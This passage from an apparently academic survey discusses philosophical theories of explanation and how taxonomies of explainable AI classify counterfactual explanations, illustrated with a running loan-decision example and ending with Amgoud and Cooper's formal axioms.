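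Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised the more damaging objection that van Fraassen puts no limits on R, so almost anything can count as an answer to almost any why-question. An astrologer could choose a relation under which the applicant's star sign explains the refusal. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, offers a way to limit this problem in machine learning. Context may determine what someone is asking, but once the question is which nearby inputs would change a prediction, only facts about the model and its decision boundary can answer it.

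The theory also does not cover the how-to-be-that question that counterfactual explanations can answer, "What would it take to get the loan?", because it is not a why-question. Charles Cross extended van Fraassen's scheme to how-questions, which ask for a way instead of a reason, and treated how-questions and why-questions as one kind of explanatory question. But his scheme also requires the topic to be true, and "the applicant gets the loan" is false. Changing the topic to "the applicant could get the loan" can fix this, and the answer then gives a way in which that is possible.

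### Lipton's difference condition

The answers in the table share a pattern that Peter Lipton made a requirement in 1990. Under his difference condition, a causal explanation of why P happened and Q did not must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For the question about Ben, the applicant's second missed payment meets this condition because Ben has nothing like it on his record. An income of 30,000 euros does not, because both of them have it.

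The lender would still have approved the applicant at 45,000 euros. This counterfactual is true, but it is the wrong answer to the question about Ben. Similarly, the fact that Elizabeth was hot did not explain why she chose the door over the air conditioning.

Lipton's difference condition needs two histories that are similar enough to compare. Elliott Sober's question "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?" fails for a related reason, since no common cause decides between the two. When the foil is the applicant's own approval, there is no second case on record, so someone has to imagine one. The imagined applicant might earn more, have spent longer in the job or have missed fewer payments. The difference condition doesn't choose among these possibilities, but the distance measure in a counterfactual search does.

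### Lewis and Woodward on causes

Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea of the closest possible world from Lewis, who also used counterfactuals to define causation. In his 1973 account, an event causally depends on a separate event if the first would not have happened without the second, and a chain of such dependences links a cause to its effect. He later held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Together, these claims imply that every causal explanation gives information about what would have happened otherwise.

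Lewis had to restrict which counterfactuals count as causal. A diamond would not be hard if its molecules did not form a tight lattice, but the lattice makes up the hardness and does not cause it. He therefore required the cause and effect to be separate events. He also used a measure of closeness that favours worlds with the same laws and much the same history as ours. Counterfactual searches use a much simpler distance measure. Philosophers have since found cases in which even the counterfactuals that meet Lewis's restrictions fail to match the causes.

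James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) replaced closeness with intervention. An intervention on X sets its value from outside, breaks its links to its usual causes, and affects Y only through X. White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, set out his definition of an explanation. To explain why Y has the value y, one needs a generalisation G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Three conditions apply:

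1. G and the statement about X are true, at least approximately.
2. According to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x.
3. At least one intervention would set X to some other value and change Y, and G gives the new value of Y correctly.

The lender's formula meets all three conditions. It gives a refusal for the applicant's actual figures and correctly gives an approval if D falls to 1. Interventions on a model are also easy, since anyone with access can change one input and run the model again. For Woodward, an explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions, and it always explains why one outcome occurred rather than an alternative.

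### Two opposed conclusions

If the question defines the explanation, as van Fraassen held, then counterfactual explanations are a separate kind, because they answer a question that no why-question expresses. But counting this way gives far too many kinds. Each row of the table above would contain a different kind, and every new colleague would add another. A short list that includes "counterfactual" requires grouping the questions, and van Fraassen's theory has no rule for doing that.

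Van Fraassen also considered, with some caution, C. L. Hamblin's thesis that a question can be identified through its possible answers. Under this thesis, the question "Which change would get me the loan?" is identified by a set of statements, each naming a change that might do it. On this view, the type of question determines the type of content in the answer and leaves only the format open.

Woodward's theory leads to the opposite conclusion. If every causal explanation must include information about what would have happened under different conditions, then any rule or equation that explains the refusal includes it too. "Counterfactual" would then describe all causal explanations and could not distinguish one kind from another.

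The argument assumes that the explanation is causal. Räz points out that some explanations are statistical, structural or mathematical. For example, a theorem may turn out to explain why large neural networks do well on data they have never seen. White and Garcez treat a model's inputs as causes of its prediction, which is reasonable because editing an input changes the output, although one could say that the lender's refusal, too, follows from arithmetic. The argument therefore holds for single predictions if Woodward's standard is correct.

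### One counterfactual or a generalisation

Ordinary counterfactual explanations do rather badly by that standard, because they give one change and its result, whereas Woodward asks for a generalisation that covers both the actual case and the changed one.

Suppose a second lender considers only missed payments and approves everyone with at most one. Both lenders refuse the applicant, and for both the closest counterfactual is one missed payment instead of two. The applicant cannot tell the lenders apart from this counterfactual alone, even though a raise to 45,000 euros would change the first lender's decision but not the second's.

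White and Garcez make the same complaint using the example of a Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and learns that he would have got a loan if he earned $35,000. He doesn't learn whether the model responds gradually to income or ignores it until exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 and an MBA would have been enough. White and Garcez compare this to a physicist listing counterfactuals without ever looking for the governing equation.

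White and Garcez's own method, CLEAR, supplies both. It fits an equation to the model's behaviour near one input, finds counterfactuals by running the model, and reports how far the equation's predictions for them differ from the model's outputs. In one case, a neural network gave a person a 26% chance of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raised this to 57%, while CLEAR's equation predicted 61%, an error of four percentage points. However, an accurate equation may be too complicated for the person it concerns. White and Garcez accept this and would give a bank customer less information than a data scientist.

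The philosopher Stefan Buijsman applies Woodward's definition to explanations of models in general. He requires a generalisation that matches the model, within a chosen margin, on the actual input and on at least one input with a different output. He argues against bare counterfactuals using the example of a window broken by a baseball. "It would not have broken if the ball had been slower" is helpful because the listener infers a rule about speed and glass. "It would not have broken if the Earth had had a different mass" can be just as true, since a heavier Earth would have pulled the ball down before it reached the window, but it is baffling until someone explains the physics. Buijsman concludes that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation, and that with a complicated model the listener may well infer the wrong one.

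Buijsman's standard also excludes methods that nearly meet it, such as LORE, which learns rules that hold near a given input. LORE might report that a bank denies a loan to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and separately that the clerk would get the loan with an income above 900. The output doesn't cover incomes between 800 and 900. Heatmaps also fail, he argues, because they show which parts of an image mattered but not how. He still considers them useful for detecting when a model relies on the wrong part of an image.

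This line is hard to draw because Woodward only requires a generalisation to cover one case with a different outcome. The statement "with two missed payments, refused; with one, and everything else the same, approved" is a function defined on two points. It is true, fits the actual case and gives the right result for one intervention, so it satisfies a literal reading of Woodward's definition. White and Garcez partly concede this when they describe counterfactuals as "at best, shallow causal explanations".

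The dispute is then about depth, of which Buijsman gives a separate account. A deeper explanation is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "because the light was red" is deeper than "because the light was scarlet", since it also holds for other shades of red. Breadth alone is not enough, because a complete table of a model's inputs and outputs would cover every case without helping anyone understand the model.

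### How much of the cause a counterfactual gives

Samuel Baron uses Woodward's account of causation but leaves aside the demand for a generalisation. On his approach, a feature counts as a cause of a prediction if changing only that feature to some other value would flip the prediction. Baron asks whether counterfactual methods are guaranteed to report genuine causes, and whether they are guaranteed to report all of them.

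He answers no to the second question, because the methods look for the closest change. In the loan model, all three features are causes by his test, but the search returns only the missed payment. This matters most to people who want to contest a decision. Baron imagines a bank that designs its distance measure so that any change of race counts as further away than the alternatives. Race could then decide the outcome and never appear in an explanation. A search that permits only changes a person could make will also leave race out, even if its designers have no bad intent.

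Baron answers yes to the first question. When a counterfactual changes several features at once, he treats the group as a single variable, which is a cause because changing it flips the prediction. Any feature in the group that is not a cause by itself is therefore part of one. This is too generous, because it can count irrelevant features as parts of causes. Suppose a counterfactual raises the applicant's income to 45,000 euros and also changes their postcode, which the lender's model does not use. Changing both flips the decision, so the postcode counts as part of a cause. The account needs the further condition that no change in the group is superfluous. The closest counterfactual always meets this condition, because undoing a superfluous change would bring the input closer to the original, but many practical methods do not guarantee finding the closest one.

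Buijsman would replace bare counterfactuals with generalisations, while Baron would keep the counterfactuals and add a searchable catalogue of all the causes, in which a person could look up race or age.

### Pluralism and explanations without a foil

Both accounts hold explanations to a single standard. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, starts from the same theory of causation and distinguishes four kinds of explanation by what someone would intervene on. Diagnostic explanations identify what inside a model led to a particular output. Expectation explanations concern the model's general behaviour. Explication explanations make an output understandable to a person, and role explanations justify using the model in its social setting. Yao rejects sorting explanations by descriptive traits such as output format, because these traits give no basis for judging whether an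 explanation succeeds.

Counterfactuals are not one of Yao's four categories. Yao puts Google's What-If tool, which presents the relevance of features as contrasts, under explication, and puts feature attributions under diagnosis. This placement is debatable because a counterfactual can do both. "One missed payment instead of two" identifies an input on which the lender's output depends, which is diagnostic, in words the applicant can follow, which is explication. Yao also says that an explication should rest on an accurate diagnosis. Diagnosis and explication therefore work better as tests of a counterfactual's truth and clarity than as separate categories for it.

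Räz is also a pluralist, but worries that the word "explanation" will lose its meaning if too many kinds are allowed. He hopes for a limited set of reasonable requests, each with a limited set of acceptable answers. He disputes the claim, which he attributes to Miller, that all explanations are contrastive. The questions "Why did this person get this prediction?", "Which input led to this prediction?" and "Which model produced it?" include no foil. A foil can even be unhelpful, because someone who asks which change to their input would flip the decision has already accepted the model, when the better question may be why the lender uses that model at all.

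One objection is that a question without a foil is too open to answer fully. Räz replies that a description of the model answers the question completely if the question concerns only the model and the model is simple enough. The loan formula is such a case. His question about the input supports his reply less well, because the answer "You earn 30,000 euros, have spent two years in the job and have missed two payments" explains the refusal only to someone who already knows how the lender uses those facts. Räz calls it a partial explanation.

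His reply still leaves explanation tied to counterfactuals, because the formula that answers a question with no foil also gives the lender's decision for every other applicant. In van Fraassen's terms, one question contains another if every complete answer to the first also completely answers the second. "Which applicants does the lender approve?" contains every forward what-if question about the lender and, once someone has chosen a distance measure, every how-to-be-that question. Räz concludes that a full description of a model makes separate counterfactuals superfluous, but only if people can grasp the description. If the model is too complex for that, they have to rely on approximations or particular counterfactuals.

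## The argument that counterfactuals are not a separate category

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), unlike Yao, sorted explanations by output format in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, because they expected different formats to need different tests. They concluded that counterfactual explanations do not need their own category, and theirs is the clearest statement of that position.

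Nauta and colleagues published their review in ACM Computing Surveys in 2023. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain", "explanation" and "interpretable". The search returned 606 results, and 494 remained after they removed workshop papers, tutorials and similar items. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine learning model, and 312 of those introduced a new method. A third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. The reviewers wanted to improve on this with a catalogue of proper tests.

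A title search of this kind misses some work on counterfactuals, such as Ustun and colleagues' *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, whose title contains none of the search words.

### Fourteen formats

Nauta and colleagues labelled each paper along six dimensions, including the types of data, model and explanation. They classified explanations only by the format of the output, not by how the method constructs it. They started from an existing list and merged or split its entries according to whether they expected the evaluation metrics to differ, which gave 14 categories.

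| Category | What the person receives |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | Logical conditions for a prediction |
| Decision tree | A branching series of conditions |
| Disentanglement | An internal encoding whose separate parts may each have a meaning |
| Feature importance | A score for each feature |
| Feature plot | A plot relating features to each other or to the outcome |
| Graph | A network of nodes and links |
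| Heatmap | Scores spread over two or more dimensions, such as an image |
| Localization | A yes-or-no mark on each feature or region |
| Prototypes | Representative examples, or parts of them |
| Representation synthesis | An artificial visualization of what the model has encoded |
| Representation visualization | A chart of the model's internal encodings |
| Text | An explanation in ordinary language |
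| White-box model | A model simple enough to serve as its own explanation |
| Other | Anything that fits nowhere else |

The reviewers grant that counterfactual explanations answer a different type of question, but hold that "the type of explanation utilized is still one of the above categories". They don't argue the point further. Their account of how they drew up the list supplies the missing steps:

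1. A category should group explanations that researchers evaluate alike.
2. How researchers evaluate an explanation depends on its format.
3. Every counterfactual explanation comes in one of the listed formats.
4. Counterfactual explanations therefore need no category of their own.

The second premise is a little stronger than what they wrote, which is that evaluation methods are "often" specific to a type of explanation.

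### Whether the formats group explanations that researchers test alike

The first premise suits a catalogue of tests, but it is less convincing for someone designing a chatbot or drafting a legal right to an explanation, who may care more about which questions people will ask. The conclusion therefore holds at most for evaluation.

Even there, the categories only loosely follow the premise. Nauta and colleagues found 29 tests that need no human participants and named the formats each one mainly applied to. They named decision trees for three tests, and for all three they also named decision rules. They named no tests for feature plots or representation visualizations. Feature importance and heatmaps are separate categories, but of the 22 tests for which they named at least one of the two, they named both for 14.

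These counts come from reading the table, not from a published objection. They may not show a problem with the categories, since the reviewers sorted formats by the differences they expected, and a format may be missing from a test only because no paper in the sample used it that way. But decision trees have a category without a single test of their own, and counterfactuals have three, so a lack of distinctive tests can't be the reason for leaving counterfactuals out.

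### Three tests that require a counterfactual

The strongest evidence against the second premise is in the same table. Three of the 29 tests make sense only for a counterfactual explanation:

- **Counterfactual compactness** measures how much of the input has to change to get the other prediction, either as a distance or as a number of changes.
- **Connectedness** asks whether a continuous path links the changed input to a real case in the training data. This guards against counterfactuals that exploit a quirk of the model in a region without any data.
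- **Pragmatism** measures how hard the change would be for the person concerned. Each feature has a cost, which can be infinite, as with becoming younger.

The loan model shows how they work. Suppose the lender's training data include the applicant's approved colleagues, Ana and Ben.

| Test | Formats named | One missed payment instead of two | 45,000 euros instead of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual compactness | Prototypes, representation synthesis, text | Distance 1 | Distance 1.5 |
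| Connectedness | Prototypes, representation synthesis | Passes; Ben has exactly these figures | Passes; Ana differs only by a higher income |
| Pragmatism | Decision rules, representation synthesis | Infinite cost | The cost of a 15,000-euro raise |

These results do not depend on the format. The missed payment is at distance 1 whether the lender presents it in a table, a sentence or a rule. Four formats appear across the three tests, and only representation synthesis appears in all three.

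Two explanations in the same format can also need different tests. "We refused you because you missed two payments" and "We would have approved you with one missed payment" are both text, but only the second changes an input. The three tests apply only to the second, because they measure how far the input was changed, whether the changed input is connected to the training data and how hard the change would be to make.

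A format-based test can even give the wrong verdict. In the Preservation Check, a researcher feeds the explanation, or data based on it, back into the model and expects the same decision as for the original input. The table lists text and prototypes among the formats for this test. But a correct counterfactual always fails it, because the changed input is supposed to get a different decision. The researcher could turn it into a test of validity by requiring the new decision instead, but would first have to know which question the explanation answers, which cannot be determined from its format alone.

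These objections, too, follow from comparing rows of the table and are not published criticisms of the paper, but they fit with published practice. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods as a single class and proposed standard benchmarks for evaluating them. The survey, which came out before the review, grouped explanations for evaluation by the trait that Nauta and colleagues left off their list.

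The three tests should not be given too much weight, though, because they were a small part of what researchers were doing at the time. Only ten of the 361 papers appear beside any of them in the table.

### The reply that these are additional properties

The best reply is that being counterfactual is a property an explanation can have in addition to its format. A text explanation, for example, can be short, accurate and counterfactual. On this view, the three tests measure that property, and the list of formats can stay as it is.

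Later work by two of the reviewers, Christin Seifert and Jörg Schlötterer, supports this. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) built *CEval*, a benchmark for methods that edit a text until a classifier labels it differently. They used one set of metrics for the counterfactual criteria, such as how often the label flips and how many words or word pieces change, and another for grammar, cohesiveness and fluency, which they describe as measures of text quality irrespective of counterfactual properties.

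The two sets of scores ranked the methods differently in their experiments. On 488 film reviews, a method called MICE, which rewrites the words with the most influence on the classifier, flipped every label, but its texts averaged 2.77 out of 5 for quality. Llama 2, a general language model that received a simple prompt and had no access to the classifier, flipped 70% of the labels and averaged 3.14. A text can therefore succeed as a counterfactual and still be poorly written, as one would expect if these are separate properties. The division is not perfectly clean, because the benchmark's counterfactual metrics include perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model and can be computed for any text.

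*CEval* also supports taking format into account. It introduces a new benchmark because the existing ones for counterfactuals covered only tabular data, which has properties that text lacks, such as continuous ranges of values. For text, *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) lists word-overlap scores and edit distance as measures of proximity, and *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) also uses edit distance. Neither measure would be a sensible way to compare two incomes. Closeness is required by the question, but how to calculate it depends on the type of data and often on the format.

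The reply therefore succeeds, but it contradicts the second premise. If a counterfactual sentence needs some tests because it is a sentence and others because it is counterfactual, evaluation does not depend on format alone. The narrower claim, that "counterfactual" does not name a format, still holds.

Being counterfactual also differs from most of the properties that the reviewers test for. Any explanation can be assessed for size or correctness, but only some explanations contain a changed input, and whether they do determines which further tests make sense. The reviewers expected an explanation's format to determine which tests apply, and they sometimes treated a trait of this kind as a category. For example, they describe localization as binary feature importance, so it differs from ordinary feature importance in whether the scores can take intermediate values.

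Adding "counterfactual" as a fifteenth format would still be a poor solution, because a counterfactual sentence would then belong under both "text" and "counterfactual". The reviewers tried to avoid such overlaps, for example by keeping decision trees out of the white-box category because trees already had their own. A seventh dimension for the type of question would be better and would fit the rest of their scheme. The *Categorization Scheme* from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, similarly separates the criteria for a good explanation from the type of explanation.

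The reviewers report that 27% of the papers introducing a method used feature importance scores, but they give no such figure for counterfactuals because they left the question out.

### Contrastivity

The paper does include the question an explanation answers in its list of twelve properties that a good explanation should have. One of these, contrastivity, concerns how well an explanation distinguishes the actual outcome from other possible outcomes. Nauta and colleagues summarise it as answering "why not?" or "what if?" questions. They class contrastivity as a property of an explanation's content, along with correctness and completeness, while format falls under composition, which they class as presentation. Their scheme therefore treats the question as part of what an explanation explains, and format as part of how it explains it.

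They list three tests under contrastivity.

**Target Sensitivity** checks that the explanation for one outcome differs from the explanation for another. For example, an image classifier's heatmap for "cat" should not look the same as its heatmap for "dog". The reviewers found this test only for heatmaps, where it matters because a plausible picture can be misleading. They cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines of any object. A stricter version of the test requires the heatmap to be empty for a class that does not appear in the image.

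Target Discriminativeness tests whether another model can predict the outcome from the explanation alone. The table lists text, disentanglement and representation synthesis for this test.

The Data Randomization Check compares a model trained on the real data with one trained on the same data with randomly changed labels. The second model can only memorise noise, so its explanations should differ from the first model's. The table lists feature importance, heatmaps and localization.

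An explanation can pass any of these tests without answering a why-not or what-if question. In the loan model, the applicant's feature scores for refusal are the scores for approval with the signs reversed. This difference is large enough to pass a test of Target Sensitivity, but the applicant cannot learn from the scores which change would get the loan approved. Target Discriminativeness is even easier to satisfy. The sentence "We refused your application" would pass, because another model could work out the outcome from it, but it does not explain the refusal.

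The tests are useful because they measure whether an explanation depends on the outcome and on what the model has learned. An explanation that fails them is unlikely to answer a why-not question well. But none of the three tests involves changing this applicant's figures and checking what the lender would then decide.

The table also links contrastivity to two of the tests that need a changed input, counterfactual compactness and pragmatism, but only as a secondary property. It lists the first mainly under compactness and the second mainly under context, which concerns the user's needs. The reviewers note one direct connection. If the distance between the input and the counterfactual is zero, contrastivity is also zero because nothing has to change. This weakens the reply somewhat, because contrastivity is the obvious property for counterfactual explanations to have in addition to their format,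 yet the tests that capture it best are listed mainly under other properties. This criticism is again an inference from the tables.

### A changed input with nothing around it

The third premise is easy to accept for most counterfactuals that people see. Nguyen and colleagues' chatbot receives its counterfactuals for tabular data as a table, then inserts the feature names and values into a prepared sentence. Both the table and the sentence are ordinary formats. *SimXAI* (2026) gives an example of a software function that is named after the question "how to be that" and returns its answer as text.

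The hard case is an explanation that consists only of a changed input. Suppose the search returns I = 3, Y = 2, D = 1, without a sentence or a picture. Nauta and colleagues accept that a counterfactual explanation can take this form, since they write that it can be a data instance, possibly a generated one, that the model assigns to a different class. For the premise to hold, one of their formats must cover this case.

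"Prototypes" is the first candidate, and the table lists it for both connectedness and counterfactual compactness. But the category is for representative examples, and the closest counterfactual represents approved applicants poorly because its score is exactly 0, the lowest the lender approves. Someone with a high income and no missed payments would represent the group better. The category does include nearest neighbours, so Ben counts as a prototype if the lender picks him as the most similar approved applicant in its records. If Ben had never applied, the same three numbers would describe an invented person and would fit the definition less well.

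"Representation synthesis" allows invented cases and includes generated data samples among its examples, but its definition covers artificial visualizations that explain a model's internal representations. A generated image of a face that a classifier would label differently fits this definition. The three numbers in the loan example do not, because they are not a visualization and the loan formula has no internal representation to explain.

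That leaves "Other", which would make the third premise true but trivial, because everything fits into a list that includes "Other". By the same reasoning, heatmaps and decision trees wouldn't need their own categories either.

This objection comes from reading the definitions, and a small change to one of them answers it. If the prototype category were defined to cover all example cases, real or invented, typical or borderline, it would include the bare changed input without the definition having to mention counterfactuals. The change is reasonable because the numbers themselves are not counterfactual. The lender could give the same I = 3, Y = 2, D = 1 to someone who asks for an example of an applicant it would only just approve. The numbers become a counterfactual explanation when the lender presents them alongside the refused applicant's own figures to answer a question about what would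 have had to be different.

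## How other classifications place counterfactuals

Nauta and colleagues left counterfactuals out of their 14 formats. Other classifications include them but place them differently. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or discuss classifications of explanation methods. In two of these papers, Belle and Papantonis call counterfactuals local explanations, while McDermid and colleagues call them example-based.

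A counterfactual can be both a local and an example-based explanation. A local explanation concerns one prediction rather than the whole model, and an example-based explanation consists of cases. "One missed payment instead of two" concerns one loan refusal, and the lender can present it as a case, so both labels fit. The labels seem to conflict only because each paper puts counterfactuals in a single category.

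Speith found that some papers sort methods by how they work, for example by whether a method alters the input and observes the output. Others sort by what a method produces, such as feature scores or examples. A "conceptual" group uses several independent dimensions, and a "mixed" group lists all these kinds of categories together as if they were mutually exclusive. But LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, could go in all four of the usual mixed categories: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

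Papers with matching categories sometimes classify the same method differently. McDermid and colleagues describe DeepLIFT, a method that scores features, as altering inputs, and a similar method called Integrated Gradients as using the model's gradients. Samek and Müller describe DeepLIFT as using gradients and Integrated Gradients as altering inputs.

Speith's remedy is to keep the dimensions separate and give each method a place in every one. A counterfactual sentence and a counterfactual rule then differ only in output format. In the results dimension, Speith puts counterfactuals under feature relevance. This is debatable, because relevance scores do not show which change would be enough to alter the outcome. The changed input would fit equally well under "examples", another category in that dimension.

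### What each classification divides

*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) starts its classification from the user's question. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) separates what an explanation shows from how it shows it. The VXAI framework (Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) groups explanations by the method or its output.

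| Classification | What it divides | Where counterfactuals go |
|---|---|---|
| Chari and colleagues | Questions | A separate type, for what-if questions |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Content, with presentation listed separately | A type of content, together with contrastive examples |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Methods and their output | Example explanations |
| Speith | Several dimensions, including method, result and format | Feature relevance, in the dimension for results |
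| Nauta and colleagues | Presentation | No category |

### Starting from the question

An ontology, in computing, is a machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Chari and colleagues built theirs to help designers of AI systems decide which explanations to offer. It contains nine types of explanation, each with a typical question and a set of sufficiency conditions, which specify what a system needs to give that explanation.

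In Chari and colleagues' ontology, the typical question for a counterfactual explanation is "What if input A was over 1000?" Such an explanation requires a different set of inputs and an alternate recommendation from the system for those inputs. The ontology records the user's preferred form of presentation separately, so a sentence, a rule or a heatmap could each deliver a counterfactual explanation. Chari and colleagues criticise an earlier classification for mixing types of explanation with forms of presentation.

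With this classification, a designer who knows what users ask can look up what the system must be able to do. The researchers tried this on a prototype that helps clinicians choose diabetes treatments. Counterfactual explanations in the prototype would let clinicians edit a patient's details and see how the recommendation changed. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) adds six more types and presents a program in which a language model identifies the type of explanation a question calls for, and other software then runs a suitable method.

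An ordinary counterfactual sentence such as "We would have approved you with one missed payment" is hard to place in the ontology. Unlike "What if input A was over 1000?", which is a forward what-if question, it answers a how-to-be-that question, and the ontology has no separate type for those. It fits better under the contrastive type, which requires the facts that led to the actual recommendation and the facts that would have led to another. The ontology's "counterfactual" type therefore leaves out much of what other researchers mean by the word.

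### Separating what is shown from how it is shown

Schwalbe and Finzel drew their classification from more than 50 surveys. They describe an explainer's output by what it explains, what type of information it contains and how it presents that information. The types include counterfactuals, examples, prototypes, feature importance, rules and plots of how a feature affects the prediction. They write that the type is "mostly independent" of the presentation form, which can be visual, textual, auditory or a combination. *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* (Emamirad, Omran and colleagues, 2023) similarly lists counterfactual and example-based explanations as types, and text and images as formats.

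Schwalbe and Finzel treat "counterfactual" as a type of content here, so they can set requirements that apply only to counterfactuals, however they are presented, such as changing few features and proposing changes that the person could make.

A counterfactual rule is hard to place, because the list of content includes rules as well as counterfactuals. "With the same income and time in the job, the lender approves anyone with at most one missed payment" is a rule, but it also tells the applicant what would have had to be different. Schwalbe and Finzel have the same overlap in their classification, where they list a method called CEM under both counterfactuals and feature importance. CEM finds the features that support a prediction and those that must be absent for it to hold.

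Schwalbe and Finzel call heatmaps a visual form of presentation, but discuss most heatmap methods under feature importance, which is a type of content. An image that highlights the regions that would have to change has counterfactual content in a visual form, but could easily be classified as feature importance because it looks like a map of importance scores. Allowing a method to have several types, as Schwalbe and Finzel do for CEM, solves both problems, but makes "counterfactual" an additional property again.

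### Counterfactuals as examples

Dembinsky and colleagues classify counterfactuals as example explanations, which consist of inputs and also include typical cases and influential training cases. Their other four types are feature attributions, concept explanations, white-box surrogates and natural language explanations. Concept explanations use ideas that people recognise, such as stripes in an image, and white-box surrogates are simple models that imitate a complicated one.

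This category covers the bare changed input, which was hard to place among the 14 formats. Its definition refers to "representative instances" but explicitly includes counterfactuals, and the changed input need not belong to a real person.

If software fills in a template with the result of another method, Dembinsky and colleagues regard the text as a rewording of that result and recommend evaluating the result itself. A sentence that a program builds from the lender's search is therefore still an example explanation. The same sentence would be a natural language explanation if a language model wrote it as its own justification, so identical sentences can belong to different types depending on their origin.

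The distinction helps trace the source of an error. If a template sentence is false, either the search or the template is at fault, whereas a language model may have invented its sentence without running the lender's model. But the first test for either sentence is to change the missed payments to one, run the lender's model and see whether it approves.

A rule such as "the lender approves this applicant at any income of at least 45,000 euros" also fits badly, because it covers many inputs and is not an example. It looks more like a small white-box surrogate. A heatmap of the necessary changes would probably belong with the feature attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues say that their types can overlap and cite methods that construct counterfactuals from surrogates or attributions.

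### A definition without a format

None of these classifications gives a precise test for whether an explanation is counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper offer a mathematical definition and work out which properties such explanations can have together.

Their theory requires each feature to have a finite number of values. Suppose, then, that the lender's applicants earn either 30,000 or 45,000 euros, have either just started their job or spent two years in it, and have missed either two payments or none. That makes eight possible applicants. The lender's formula refuses three of them, all with two missed payments:

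| Income (I) | Years in the job (Y) | Missed payments (D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The first row is the original applicant.

In Amgoud and Cooper's terms, a literal is a feature with a value, such as D = 2. A partial assignment is a set of literals with at most one per feature, and an instance has exactly one per feature. A classifier, κ (kappa), assigns each instance to a class, here "approved" or "refused". A query Q consists of the available features, values and classes; the classifier; and the instance x whose class needs explaining. A counterfactual explainer L is a function that takes any query and returns a set of partial assignments, L(Q), and each E in that set is a counterfactual.

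This definition is very permissive, since an explainer could return any literals at all. The axioms narrow it down by describing properties that one might want an explainer to have. They use three more pieces of notation:

- x↓E is the instance x after the values in E have replaced its own. For the applicant, x↓{I = 4.5} has an income of 45,000 euros, two years in the job and two missed payments.
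- x ⊖ E is the set of instances that differ from x in exactly the literals in E. For E = {D = 2}, it contains only the applicant with no missed payments.
- Core(c) is the set of literals that all instances in class c share. For refusals, it is {D = 2}.

Each axiom must hold for every query, and those that mention E must hold for every E in L(Q).

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every query gets at least one explanation | L(Q) ≠ ∅ |
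| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty | ∅ ∉ L(Q) |
| Equivalence | Instances in the same class get the same explanations | If κ(x) = κ(x′), then L(Q) = L(Q′) |
| Feasibility | An explanation cites only values that the instance has | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | An explanation cites only values that the whole class shares | E ⊆ Core(κ(x)) |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly the cited values changes the class, whatever the new values | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every y in x ⊖ E |
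| Novelty | An explanation cites only values that the instance lacks | E ∩ x = ∅ |
| Strong Validity | No instance with the cited values is in the original class | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for every instance y with E ⊆ y |
| Weak Validity | Giving this instance the cited values changes its class | κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x) |

Some axioms imply others. Strong Validity, for example, implies Weak Validity, because a change that works for everyone works for this applicant. Sceptical Validity constrains only explanations that cite the applicant's own values, because if E contains a new value, x ⊖ E is empty and the axiom holds automatically.

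### Which properties conflict

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can satisfy Success together with any of these combinations:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

The loan model shows why Feasibility and Weak Validity conflict. Feasibility lets the lender cite only the applicant's actual figures. Weak Validity requires that the decision change when the lender writes the cited figures into the application. If the lender cites D = 2, the application still has two missed payments and a score of −3, so the lender still refuses. Citing any other selection of the applicant's own figures also leaves the decision unchanged. To change it, the lender has to cite something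 like D = 0, which is not true of the applicant. An explainer can satisfy both axioms only by returning nothing, which Success forbids.

Each axiom is reasonable on its own, but no single set of values can satisfy both. Feasibility suits an applicant who wants to know which facts counted against them, and Weak Validity suits one who wants to know what would have worked.

This conflict arises with every classifier, but other conflicts depend on the model. Coreness causes no problem for the small lender's refusals, which all share D = 2, but its approvals have no feature value in common. One approved applicant earns 45,000 euros, has two years in the job and has missed two payments, while another earns 30,000 euros, has just started and has missed none, so under coreness the lender can cite nothing to either applicant. An explainer must handle every possible query, so one such case is enough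 for the proof.

Every conflict includes Success because an explainer that never returns anything satisfies the other eight axioms. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that every combination is possible except those ruled out by these conflicts or by the implications between axioms.

### Five types of counterfactual

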